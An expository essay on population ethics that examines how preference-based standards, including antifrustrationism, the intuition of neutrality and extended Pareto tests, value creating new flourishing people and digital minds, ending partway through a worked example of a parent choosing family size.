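# How preference-based standards value the creation of new flourishing beings

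## Judging a future by what existing people want

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One of its central questions is whether adding a person with a good life makes the world better. A preference standard is any rule that ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences. It gives no obvious answer to this question, because the preferences it counts usually belong to people who already exist, and someone who has not been created has no preferences.

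This hardly matters for most policies, but it matters a great deal for the far future. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a good example, which it calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They are free to choose among many cultures and to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the view that such abundance and freedom are basically enough for a future to realise most of what was possible "easygoing liberalism".

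Everyone alive in common-sense utopia gets almost everything they want, but they use only a small fraction of the accessible universe's resources. They could have settled other stars and created vastly more people there, or digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware and could have experiences or preferences that matter morally), but they did not, and almost no one minds. Most people will not want a bigger society if it does not make existing people better off, and the Forethought essay concludes that its absence may therefore never look like a failing. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the improvement from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the improvement from there to the best achievable futures. Whether he is right depends on whether it is a loss that those additional beings never exist, even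 though nobody suffers from their absence.

A preference standard can't rank anything until we specify whose preferences count, which of their preferences count, and how to combine them.

### Whose preferences

The case of a couple deciding whether to have a child is enough to show how the main options differ. *How Important Is Population Ethics?*, a 2014 post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, describes Lucia and Leo, who never meet, so their daughter Linda, who would have had a happy life, never exists. Suppose instead that they do meet and are now deciding whether to have a child.

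Present people are those alive at the time of the decision, including Lucia and Leo but not Linda. Necessary people are those who will exist whatever the couple decide. They include Lucia and Leo, and also a baby whom strangers in another city will have next year. Actual people are those who exist at some time, past, present or future, so whether Linda is one of them depends on what her parents do.

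| | Present | Necessary | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucia and Leo | yes | yes | yes |
| The strangers' baby, due next year | no | yes | yes |
| Linda, if the couple have her | no | no | yes |
| Linda, if they do not | no | no | no |

Philosophers call the corresponding views presentism, necessitarianism and actualism. Greaves writes in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, that any of these views lets the couple say that Linda's prospective happiness gives them no moral reason to have her, provided, in the case of actualism, that they don't in fact have her. Each view also has consequences that Greaves finds deeply implausible. If only present people matter, a future where everyone lives in bliss is no better than one where equally many people live in torment, as long as none of them is alive yet. Under actualism, the ranking of two futures depends on which one happens, so a mediocre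 future can outrank a blissful one with different inhabitants simply because the mediocre one happens.

Under necessitarianism, the ranking of two outcomes depends on which other options are available. Suppose Lucia and Leo can have Linda with a good life, have her with a much poorer life that suits them slightly better, or stay childless. Linda is not a necessary person, because she would not exist if they stayed childless. Her interests therefore don't count, and the poorer life ranks above the good one. If staying childless is not an option, she becomes a necessary person and the ranking can reverse.

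For large choices, the difference between present and necessary people nearly disappears. Which sperm meets which egg depends on small differences in timing, so a policy that changes much of the world also changes which children people later have. Bostrom (2003) concludes in *Astronomical Waste* that such a policy will typically not raise or lower any future person's wellbeing, because different people will exist under different policies. The Uehiro Centre post gives the example of a donor who can raise the quality of life of 100 million living people by 10 per cent with deworming pills, or spend the same money on climate policy and make life 10 per cent better for a future population of 100 billion. Because the climate policy also changes who those 100 billion people are, a standard that counts only necessary people gives them no weight and favours the pills.

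At the scale of a civilisation's future, then, counting only necessary people is much the same as counting only people who already exist. Nearly all the inhabitants of common-sense utopia fall outside that group. They are new beings, humans or digital minds, who will exist only if someone chooses to create them, and their contentment counts only to the extent that people alive now want it.

### Which of their preferences

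Lucia may want to raise a child and also want humanity to spread among the stars long after her death. A preference-based standard can count both wishes or only the one about her own life.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, wanting very much for the stranger to recover, and never hearing of the matter again. The stranger does recover. On the unrestricted theory, which counts the fulfilment of every desire, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He thought this implausible and rejected the theory. The Success Theory, as he called it, counts only desires about one's own life. A wish that one's children flourish doesn't count, but a wish to be a successful parent does, and that wish can fail even after the parent has died. The question is still open, and *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant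 Desires* defends the unrestricted theory against examples like Parfit's.

Parfit was asking what is good for a person, but a standard for whole futures has to settle a slightly different question. One can agree that the cure did nothing for Parfit and still think that his wish deserves some weight when a society chooses. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a separate reason for leaving such wishes out. BLTC Research's *Preference* sets out his distinction between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. A sum that includes external preferences counts a popular person's good through her own wishes and again through the wishes of everyone who is fond of her. Similarly, the wishes of people who dislike someone count against her good. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, considers a bigoted majority who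 want a small minority gone, and argues that a liberal theory should give no weight to satisfying racist or malicious preferences.

Whether a standard counts all preferences or only personal ones can almost entirely determine how it values creating new beings. A wish that happy strangers exist a thousand years from now is about as external as a preference can be. A standard limited to personal preferences excludes that wish along with the bigot's, leaving wishes such as Lucia's to be a mother. If all preferences count, new beings get whatever weight existing people's ideals give them, which could be a lot or almost nothing.

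Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, judges the development of superintelligent AI by the interests of people alive now, chiefly their remaining years of life, and explicitly sets aside future generations and digital minds. He assumes that each person would live 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in 2003, when he reasoned as a standard utilitarian who counts all possible future lives: reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. In a discussion of the 2026 paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that existing people also want things beyond their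 own life-years. A reply described the paper's stance as a possible component of a more complex view, without calling it the correct one.

### How the preferences combine

Chang explains that economists generally define a person's utility as the satisfaction of her preferences over states of the world. Utilitarians add these utilities up, while Pareto principles rank states by agreement among people's preferences. On the weak Pareto principle, state x is better than state y if everyone prefers x. On the strong principle, x is better if at least one person prefers x and nobody prefers y.

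Adding up people's utilities allows one person's gain to outweigh another's loss, but it requires a common scale. The usual construction of utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based on choices among gambles, allows each person's numbers to be stretched or shifted, so we can't use it to determine whether Lucia wants something more than Leo does. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that such comparisons require additional structure. The Pareto test doesn't need a common scale, but it can't rank two options when one person prefers the first and another prefers the second.

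Neither the sum of existing people's utilities nor the Pareto principles count the lives of the new beings themselves. Suppose a society could create a billion flourishing minds on a distant planet without burdening anyone, and no existing person cares either way. The sum stays the same, and neither Pareto principle ranks the outcome as better. If the project slightly annoys one resident, the sum and the strong Pareto principle both count against it. If a thousand other residents mildly favour it, the sum may come out in its favour, but the Pareto test ranks neither outcome above the other.

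### The main views in population ethics

Theories of population are mostly about wellbeing. MacAskill lists three accounts of wellbeing: good experiences, satisfied preferences, or objective goods such as knowledge and friendship. The theories differ over how adding a life affects the value of an outcome. Suppose ten people each have a lifetime wellbeing of 8, on a scale where life becomes worth living at 0, and Linda is added at 3.

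The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing over everyone who ever lives. The sum goes from 80 to 83, so on this view Linda makes the world better. The main objection is that the view implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

The average view judges a world by its wellbeing per head, which falls from 8 to about 7.5 when Linda is added. On this view her existence makes the world worse, although her life is worth living and she harms no one. Greaves adds that the view sometimes implies it is better to add a few people with miserable lives than many people with modestly good ones.

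Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's wellbeing before adding, so a new life improves an outcome only if its wellbeing exceeds that level. With the level at 5, the ten people total 30 and the eleven total 28, so adding Linda again makes the outcome worse. A low level brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, and a high one implies that creating quite decent lives makes an outcome worse.

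On the simplest person-affecting views, Linda's arrival is neither better nor worse, apart from its effects on others. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) argued that utilitarians should ask only how an act affects people, and that the unborn are not a special kind of people whom acts can affect. He later summarized his view in a famous slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality. He thinks it is our most common intuition on the subject and shares it, but he is also one of its main critics because he doubts that any coherent theory can capture it.

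A preference standard need not be person-affecting. If it sums the satisfied preferences of everyone who will ever exist, it is a version of the total view, provided that creating a preference and then satisfying it adds value, which philosophers dispute. If it counts only the preferences of people who already exist, its conclusions resemble those of a person-affecting view, except that existing people may want new beings to exist for those beings' own sake.

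### A scale for whole futures

In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare whole futures on a numerical scale. Extinction, with no morally valuable successor to humanity, has a value of 0. The best feasible future has a value of 1, where "best feasible" means as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5.

On this scale, a future has value p when it is exactly as good as a lottery that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise, because the lottery's expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A future at 0.5 is therefore as good as an even chance of the best future or extinction, and one at 0.1 is as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 gains as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, so crossing 0.5 adds no extra value. Futures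 worse than extinction have negative values.

Each moral view with a consistent ranking of gambles assigns its own numbers to futures. Easygoing liberalism puts common-sense utopia at 0.5 or higher, while the total view may put it close to 0, a shortfall of nearly 1. Some theories do not fit on this scale, including person-affecting theories on which outcomes with different populations are incomparable.

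The gambles measure how good a prospect is but don't settle what anyone should choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that if most seemingly wonderful futures are low on the scale, then for many of them, one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over a guarantee of that future. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and they allow that someone could hope for the gamble and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

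### From one child to most of a civilisation's resources

Lucia and Leo's decision concerns one life, and biology limits how many such decisions a generation can make. With abundance, decisions about creating new lives would involve a much larger share of resources. Bostrom observed in 2003 that material resources benefit people much less once their basic needs are met; Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. A very rich civilisation might give its living members nearly all they want for themselves and still have most of its resources left. The Forethought essay adds that during the first periods of space settlement, settlers would claim essentially everything that anyone will ever be able to reach, and that AI-driven industrial growth could make this happen within years or decades.

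An obvious use for those resources would be to run digital minds. Software can copy itself as fast as the hardware allows, while a human baby takes nine months, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could soon outnumber humans by a wide margin. They would probably also need far fewer resources per mind. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life, even before counting the possibility that some think thousands of times faster than we do. Designers could also give them preferences that are trivial to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist.

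On the total view, most of what the civilisation could achieve then lies in how it uses the leftover resources. On a standard that counts only existing people's preferences, those resources matter only so far as existing people want something from them. They might want a lot from them. Bostrom suggested that people now alive could one day use astronomical resources to live for perhaps billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, and he saw no clear reason why the benefit of each further year must shrink. A preference standard would then favour using the resources to extend existing people's lives, and to create new people only if existing people also wanted that.

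## Does creating a new preference and satisfying it add value?

A preference standard can count the preferences of everyone who will ever exist, including beings that someone chooses to create, without implying that creating them is good. A new being has preferences that nobody would otherwise have had. One can view satisfying them as a gain, or as removing a need that someone produced. The disagreement comes partly from an ambiguity in the idea that value lies in satisfying preferences.

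### The forest and the wish for the forest

Many people want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. If it does, the forest still exists and their preference is satisfied. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, asked which of these facts is valuable in itself according to preference utilitarianism, the form of utilitarianism that bases intrinsic value on preferences. Österberg defended the satisfaction view, on which the combination of a preference and its satisfaction has intrinsic value. Rabinowicz defended the object view, on which the forest's survival is valuable in itself because people want it.

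They connected the two views with two pictures of an impartial person, a spectator and a participant. The spectator steps back from her own concerns and wishes everyone well. Wishing people well doesn't commit her to wanting what they want, as Rabinowicz (1996) explains in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a short Swedish version of the paper. She therefore cares that people get what they want, whatever it is. The participant imagines herself in each person's place and takes over that person's preferences. If someone wants the forest to survive, she comes to want the forest itself to survive.

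McNaughton and Garrard (1996), who reviewed the joint paper, found the argument about the participant plausible but seriously doubted the one about the spectator. They asked why a spectator too detached to care about forests should still care whether people get the forests they want. They thought a simpler source for the satisfaction view was the utilitarian idea that only welfare matters, combined with the idea that people fare well when they get what they want.

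Rabinowicz objects mainly that the satisfaction view assigns value to our getting what we want and none to the things we want. Someone who longs to understand relativity out of pure curiosity wants the understanding, and may not care at all about having one more satisfied desire. Someone whose only desire was to have satisfied desires would have nothing to satisfy, a point he takes from Joseph Butler's criticism of hedonism. He allows that getting what one wants could be one good among many, but finds it hard to understand how it could be the only one.

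### What the two views imply about a new mind

Suppose an engineer can create a digital mind that only wants a garden on Mars, and can also plant the garden. For simplicity, each satisfied preference is worth 1 on the satisfaction view, and a garden that some existing person wants is worth 1 on the object view. We set aside for now any harm in leaving a preference unsatisfied.

| | Satisfaction view, nobody else wants a garden | Object view, nobody else wants a garden | Satisfaction view, Lucia already wants one | Object view, Lucia already wants one |
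|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mind, no garden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No mind, garden | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mind and garden | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

On the satisfaction view, if the engineer plants the garden, creating the mind as well adds 1 whether or not anyone else cares about gardens, because it creates a new combination of a wish and its fulfilment. On the object view, creating the mind adds nothing. If Lucia already wants the garden, planting it is good, but adding the mind doesn't make it better. If nobody else wants the garden, it is worthless even though the new mind likes it.

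These figures for the object view assume that only the preferences of people who already exist determine what is valuable. Rabinowicz insists that only actual people's preferences count, even when we judge an imaginary situation. A participant who had to adopt every conceivable being's point of view would face so many conflicting preferences that they might cancel each other out. He admits that he has no further justification for favouring actual people. He observes that we calmly tolerate the horrors of merely possible worlds, and asks why we should care more about merely possible points of view.

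But once the engineer has created the mind, it is actual too, and its wish can make the garden valuable. This still gives the engineer no reason to create the mind. On Rabinowicz's version of the view, whatever actual preferences make valuable is valuable in every possible world, including worlds where nobody wants it. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Krister Bykvist. People fix the length of a metre by convention, but an umbrella one metre long would have been just as long if they had chosen a different standard. The garden would likewise have been just as good if the mind had never existed.

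The two views differ most over minds that want something that is already true. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. On the satisfaction view, every copy of such a mind can be a gain, but on the object view there is no gain because the stars already exist.

The result changes if the new being wants things for itself. Linda, once born, wants to have friends and to see the sea, and neither can happen without her. If her preferences count, the world with Linda contains good things that the childless world lacks. But her preferences don't count if her parents never have her, and then the childless world lacks nothing. Rabinowicz's answer to a related objection suggests he might say that value is relative to a set of actual preferences, and that we can ask what is valuable relative to each set. That may be accurate, but Lucia and Leo can't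 learn from it which set to use while they are deciding whether to have Linda.

van Roojen (1996) sketched an object view without the restriction to actual preferences. Suppose that the things a person wants make up her good, so that Linda's good consists of the friends and the sea, and not of having her wishes met. A benevolent observer thinking about a world with different inhabitants would then want for them whatever they would want for themselves. On this version Linda's wants could matter before anyone has decided to create her. So it is the restriction to actual preferences that keeps new beings from adding value, more than the decision to value objects instead of satisfaction.

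The choice between the views may also make no difference to how well off anyone is. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) gives the example of Ronnie, who wants to dance. On the object view, dancing is good for him. On the satisfaction view, which Van Weelden calls the combo view, the combination of his dancing and his desire to dance is good for him. Both views can imply that Ronnie's life goes better by exactly the same amount when he dances, while differing on which things are good for him and why.

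For someone who adds up wellbeing, as on the total view, that agreement is enough. If Linda's life scores 3 on both accounts, creating her adds 3 either way. The dispute matters when a preference standard assigns value directly to wanted things or to satisfied wants, rather than through anyone's wellbeing. McNaughton and Garrard concluded that the object view isn't a form of utilitarianism, since it allows a world without any preferences to be valuable. In their limiting case, people prefer a world with no sentient beings, which makes such a world good.

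### Fehige's case against extra preferences

The satisfaction view allows that new preferences could add value but doesn't establish that they do. Fehige (1998) assumes in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. Fehige and Wessels (1998) state the conviction behind this assumption in *Preferences*, the volume that contains the paper: in essence, morality is all about welfare and welfare is all about preferences.

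Fehige argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is just as good as having no preference, and having a frustrated preference is worse than either. He calls this position antifrustrationism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

In his example, someone gives a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want a certain tree to be red, and then paints the tree red. Kate now has a satisfied preference that she didn't have before, but it is hard to believe that she is better off. If satisfied preferences were good in themselves, giving her the pill and painting the tree would benefit her, and doing the same with a second tree would benefit her more.

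Kate's case damages the idea that every satisfied desire adds value, but it is much weaker evidence about new lives. Her desire is pointless, and someone else gave it to her. It also isn't about her own life, so a standard limited to such desires, like Parfit's Success Theory, would ignore it. Giving her a piano and a pill that made her love music for the rest of her life would be less obviously useless. One can agree with Fehige about the tree and still think that Linda's friendships would make the world better.

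Cases in which a pill replaces someone's desires give antifrustrationism better support. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a man who loves his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and who would have a very happy life without such a pill. If newly created satisfactions count as much as any others, replacing his attachments with ones that are easier to satisfy could be an improvement, even though he objects. According to antifrustrationism, the new satisfactions count for nothing, so they can't make up for frustrating his existing desires.

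### A scale on which nothing is above zero

The consequences for whole lives follow by arithmetic. Give a satisfied preference a value of 0, the same as no preference, and give a frustrated one a negative value equal to its strength. The value of a world is then

V = −(sum of the strengths of all its frustrated preferences).

Suppose Linda would have 1,000 equally strong preferences over her lifetime, and 990 of them would be satisfied. If each satisfied preference counted +1 and each frustrated one −1, her life would add 980. Antifrustrationism counts only the frustrated ones, so on that view her life adds −10. If all 1,000 were satisfied, it would add 0, the same as if she never existed.

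No life can therefore add more than 0 in itself, and an empty world is never worse than a populated one. Since almost everyone has some disappointments, almost every life has negative value in itself. Even common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion delighted inhabitants, would be worse than a planet where nobody had ever lived if each inhabitant had one small unfulfilled wish.

Fehige concluded that people who think of themselves as maximising preference satisfaction should call themselves minimisers of preference frustration. In his view, we are obliged to satisfy beings who have preferences, but not to create satisfied beings.

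None of this implies that we should kill anyone. Most people want to go on living, and many want children or want humanity to continue, so killing them would frustrate many strong preferences. Vinding (2022) draws this distinction between continuing a life and starting one in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*. Many views on which a new happy life adds nothing still imply that it is bad to thwart the interests of happy children who already exist. A new child may also spare other people frustration, as a friend, a carer or the child that Lucia and Leo badly wanted. An antifrustrationist can therefore approve of quite a lot of procreation in practice.

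But these reasons all concern what the child does for others. Once existing people have nearly everything they want, an antifrustrationist has almost no reason to create another billion people, and some reason not to, because some of their preferences would be frustrated. Antifrustrationism also implies that it would have been better, or at least no worse, if nobody had ever existed. Parfit (2017) noted that some principles that consider only whether an act is worse for someone similarly imply that it would not be worse if there were no people. Antifrustrationism goes further and ranks an empty world above any world that contains frustration.

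### Singer's moral ledger

Peter Singer had described preferences in a similar way before Fehige, comparing them to debts. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. Creating a being whose preferences are all satisfied therefore leaves the ledger balanced, while creating one with a few unsatisfied preferences leaves it slightly in debit.

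Comparing wants to debts suits hunger or pain well, but it suits curiosity less well, since people often seek out new interests and are glad to have them even when they can't pursue them fully. People would also rather not have a debt in the first place, so describing every want as a debt already assumes much of what antifrustrationists need to show.

Singer himself became dissatisfied with the view that an unsatisfied preference is bad and that satisfying it only removes the badness. This view implies that a couple would do something wrong, other things being equal, by having a child whose life would be wonderful apart from a few unfulfilled desires. In the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*, he compared a universe without sentient life with one whose inhabitants lead rich and happy lives, and he thought the inhabited one better. The view can't support that judgement, so he considered whether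 some things have value that doesn't depend on preferences.

By 2014, when he published *The Point of View of the Universe* with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Singer had become a hedonistic utilitarian, holding that pleasure and the absence of pain are what ultimately matter. He changed his view partly because of population ethics and partly because he had come to believe in objective reasons for action. That belief led him to give up R. M. Hare's account of moral judgement, which he had used to support his preference utilitarianism.

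### Broome's three outcomes

Many people who reject antifrustrationism still share the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome's main argument against this intuition compares three outcomes. Lucia and Leo can stay childless, have a daughter Linda with a fair life (wellbeing 3), or have Linda with a better life (wellbeing 6). Nobody else is affected. Suppose "neutral" means that the world is equally good with or without the added person.

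1. Having Linda at 3 is as good as having no child.
2. Having no child is as good as having Linda at 6.
3. If "equally good" is transitive, having Linda at 3 is therefore as good as having her at 6.

Having Linda at wellbeing level 6 is clearly better than having her at a lower level, because the same people exist and one of them is better off. So at most one level of wellbeing can be exactly as good as not existing, though the intuition that adding a person is neutral was supposed to cover a wide range of good lives. A critical-level view fits this limit, since it treats a new life as neutral only at the critical level. Antifrustrationism also fits, because it treats only a life without any frustration as neutral. If Linda's two lives differ only in how much frustration they contain, both are worse than no life.

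The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) reaches the same difficulty in *It's Good To Create Happy People* with an example of three buttons. The first creates Bob at wellbeing 100. The second raises the wellbeing of Joe, who already exists, by half a unit. The third creates Bob at 10 and raises Joe by a full unit. If creating Bob counts for nothing, the second button is better than the first, and the third is better than the second. But creating Bob at 100 is plainly better than creating him at 10 and giving Joe one unit, so the ranking is circular.

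### Outcomes that can't be compared

The usual response to Broome's contradiction is to deny that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good". Someone choosing between careers in law and medicine may find neither better, and a slightly higher salary in law needn't make law the better choice. If the two careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better. Philosophers call such options incomparable. Having no child could be incomparable both with having Linda at 3 and with having her at 6, although 6 is better than 3. Incomparability isn't transitive, so the contradiction disappears.

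A supposedly neutral addition can cancel a real benefit to someone else. In Bentham's Bulldog's example, Bob and Jane both have a wellbeing of 3. We can leave things as they are, add Janice at 3, or add Janice at 1 and raise Jane to 4. Adding Janice at 3 is better than adding her at 1 and raising Jane, because total wellbeing is 9 instead of 8 and everyone is equally well off. If adding Janice at 1 and raising Jane were better than leaving things alone, then by transitivity adding Janice at 3 would be too, but on the neutral view it isn't. So adding Janice at 1 and raising Jane can't be better than leaving things alone, even though raising Jane by itself would be an improvement, Bob loses nothing, and Janice has a life worth living.

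The incomparability is also strangely insensitive to size. If the law career offered vastly more pay and most of the year off, it would be better than the medical one. But creating Tim is supposedly incomparable with creating no one, whether his wellbeing would be 10 or a trillion. A defender can answer that careers are incomparable because each has advantages that are hard to weigh against the other's, whereas nobody exists in the childless outcome for whom Tim's life would be an improvement, however high his wellbeing. This is a fair answer, but it makes the incomparability harder to explain. If nothing is at stake for anyone on either side, it seems natural to call the two outcomes equally good, and Broome's argument ruled that out.

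### Reasons that depend on the options

Another response is to give up a single ranking of outcomes and ask what Lucia and Leo may choose from each set of options. If they can only stay childless or have Linda at 3, either is permissible. If they can also have her at 6, having her at 3 becomes wrong, because if they have her, they should give her the better life. They may still choose to stay childless.

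Johann Frick's *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) defends this approach by arguing that the reason to make someone's life go well is conditional on that person's existence, much as the reason to keep a promise is conditional on having made it. Nobody has to make promises just to keep them, but anyone who makes one should keep it, and someone who expects to break a promise has a reason not to make it.

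This gives up a familiar kind of consistency, since whether Lucia and Leo may have Linda at 3 rather than have no child depends on an option they don't take. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. The comparison is a little unfair, because the diner learns nothing new about apple or blueberry from hearing about cherry, while the possibility of a better life gives Linda a complaint she wouldn't otherwise have.

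A harder case in the same essay has three options: create no one, create Jane at 10 while giving Bob 500 units, or create Jane at 100,000. It seems wrong to create Jane at 10 when she could have had so much more. It also seems wrong to create no one, since Bob could have gained a great deal and Jane could have had a good life. Creating Jane at 100,000 is then the only permissible choice. Without the option that benefits Bob, though, the same view would allow creating no one, so adding a forbidden option would create a duty to have a child. Defenders can reply that nobody can use a forbidden option as grounds for complaining about the childless choice. They must then accept that it is permissible to deny Bob a large benefit because the only way to provide it would give Jane, who doesn't exist, a much worse life than she could have had.

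One way to remove the dependence on options leads back to Fehige's view. Suppose we can create a fully satisfied preference, the same preference partly frustrated, or no preference. A conditional view permits creating the fully satisfied preference or none, and forbids creating the frustrated one. If we turn these permissions into a fixed ranking, the forbidden option ranks below both permitted ones even when fewer options are available. Creating no preference then always ranks above creating one that isn't fully satisfied. If we also treat the two permitted options as equally good, the result is antifrustrationism, including its conclusion about empty worlds.

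### Happy and miserable new lives

Few people are as neutral about creating miserable lives as about creating happy ones. The asymmetry in population ethics is the view that creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is not good, apart from its effects on others. A preference standard can easily explain the asymmetry if it treats frustrated preferences as bad and satisfying a preference as only preventing its frustration.

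The usual argument for neutrality doesn't easily explain the asymmetry. It assumes that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone, and Linda would not have been worse off if she had never existed. Bentham's Bulldog points out that, by the same reasoning, a machine that creates babies over a furnace would be acceptable, since those babies would not otherwise have existed. Anyone who holds the asymmetry therefore needs a reason for treating suffering and flourishing differently.

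Conditional reasons are meant to explain why we have reason not to create a miserable child but no reason to create a happy one. A miserable child's suffering gives the child a complaint against the couple who had it, but if a couple doesn't have a happy child, nobody in the resulting world can complain about that. *Against Conditional Beneficence* replies that reasons can favour a world as well as oppose it. If a person's suffering in a world counts against bringing that world about, her flourishing there should count for it. The defence works only if moral reasons consist of possible complaints, which is close to the point in dispute.

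In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill claimed that any argument for the badness of creating suffering would also be a good argument for the goodness of creating flourishing. Vinding thinks this is much too strong. One may hold that suffering is a problem wherever it occurs, but that the absence of pleasure is not a problem if nobody is deprived of it. On some theories of wellbeing, including some associated with Epicurus, happiness is just the absence of cravings, frustrations and other disturbances. In that case, nothing could make an untroubled person better off, not even intense pleasure. A new life could at best reach this undisturbed state, which would avoid a harm but not add a good.

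MacAskill and Vinding also disagree about what ordinary people think. MacAskill cited a study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, in which participants were as positive about a new happy person as they were negative about a new unhappy one. Vinding replies that this describes only one question in the study. On another, participants on average required at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they considered a population better than none. A pilot asked 172 people about pushing a button to create a new world, and their median requirement was 100 happy people for every unhappy one.

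One of the study's authors responded to Vinding with another pilot, in which 101 participants rated the creation of a single person on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). Creating a happy person averaged 4.4, barely above the midpoint, and creating an unhappy one averaged 1.4. The author attributed this apparently strong support for the asymmetry mostly to the wording, which involved a magical machine, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one such study. Because the answers vary this much with the framing, they are poor evidence for either side.

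If "not good" means exactly neutral, the asymmetry also implies that having children is bad on the whole, because some children will have terrible lives and the good lives can't offset them. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that it would then be extremely good to hasten the extinction of life, even if almost everyone were going to have a great life. Treating happy lives as incomparable with nonexistence softens this, because adding both kinds of life might then be neither better nor worse than adding neither. But adding enough happy lives could then also stop a world full of misery from counting as bad, which people who hold the asymmetry presumably don't want either.

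The 2025 essay's positive argument is simpler than its button cases. Love, friendship and happiness are good, so it is good to bring more of them into the world. The essay quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes that his objection to neutrality comes from a kind of love towards life and the world, and that the chance to have been alive amid such beauty and strangeness seems to him incredibly precious. Someone who accepts the contentment theory can agree that Carlsmith would lose something if he died tomorrow, since he cares about continuing to live. But they must deny that the friends and music in his life were worth having for any reason other than that they satisfied his wish for them or kept him from being troubled. That is a lot to deny, and Rabinowicz found the same difficulty in the satisfaction view, which holds that everything we want is worthless and yet it matters that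 we get it.

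## Comparing outcomes when the number of people is itself a choice

The usual preference standard in economics is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. The test compares two outcomes person by person, so it works only if the same people live in both. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt set out to extend Pareto efficiency to cases where people choose how many children to have in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (2007).

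In a simple example, two people each consume one unit of a good in the first outcome, while in the second only one of them exists and consumes two units. The person who exists in both outcomes is better off in the second. The other person doesn't exist there, so we can't say whether she is better or worse off, and the Pareto test is undefined.

### Two extensions of the Pareto test

Golosov and colleagues start from a list of everyone who might ever live, identifying each person by their place in a family tree, for instance as the second child of the third child of person 1. Their two tests treat people who are never born in opposite ways. Here uᵢ(x) denotes person i's utility in outcome x.

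- Outcome y A-dominates outcome x if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for everyone alive in both, and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one of them. An outcome is A-efficient if no feasible outcome A-dominates it.
- Outcome y P-dominates outcome x if the same inequalities hold for everyone on the list, born or not. An outcome is P-efficient if no feasible outcome P-dominates it.

The A refers to people who are alive and the P to populations. Applying A-efficiency doesn't require a view about what it is like never to exist. But it makes an additional child's value depend entirely on what the child does for parents, grandparents, siblings and anyone else who lives in both outcomes. The child's own enjoyment of life matters only if one of those people cares about it. This is close to counting only necessary people, except that the people who count change with each pair of outcomes we compare.

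P-efficiency includes the child directly, but to apply it we must assign her a utility for not being born. Nobody can observe that utility, and Golosov and colleagues take no stand on what it should be. If we make the natural assumption that every life is better than not being born, the population can never be too large by the P test, because any outcome with fewer people is worse for those it leaves out.

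### A parent who can have up to nine children

In the paper's first example, one parent decides how many children to have. Golosov and colleagues leave the quantities as symbols, so the following numbers are only an illustration. The parent has 100 units of goods, and each child costs 10 units to raise. Each child has 36 units of her own, which nobody can transfer. A person's own wellbeing is the square root of what she consumes, so every child has a wellbeing of 6. The parent also cares about her children, and with f of them her utility is

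√(100 − 10f) + 0.5 · f^0.5 · √36.

| Children | Parent's own wellbeing | Parent's utility, including concern for children | Sum of everyone's own wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 13.75 | 31.7 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 13.78 | 37.1 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 13.67 | 42.3 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 12.16 | 57.2 |

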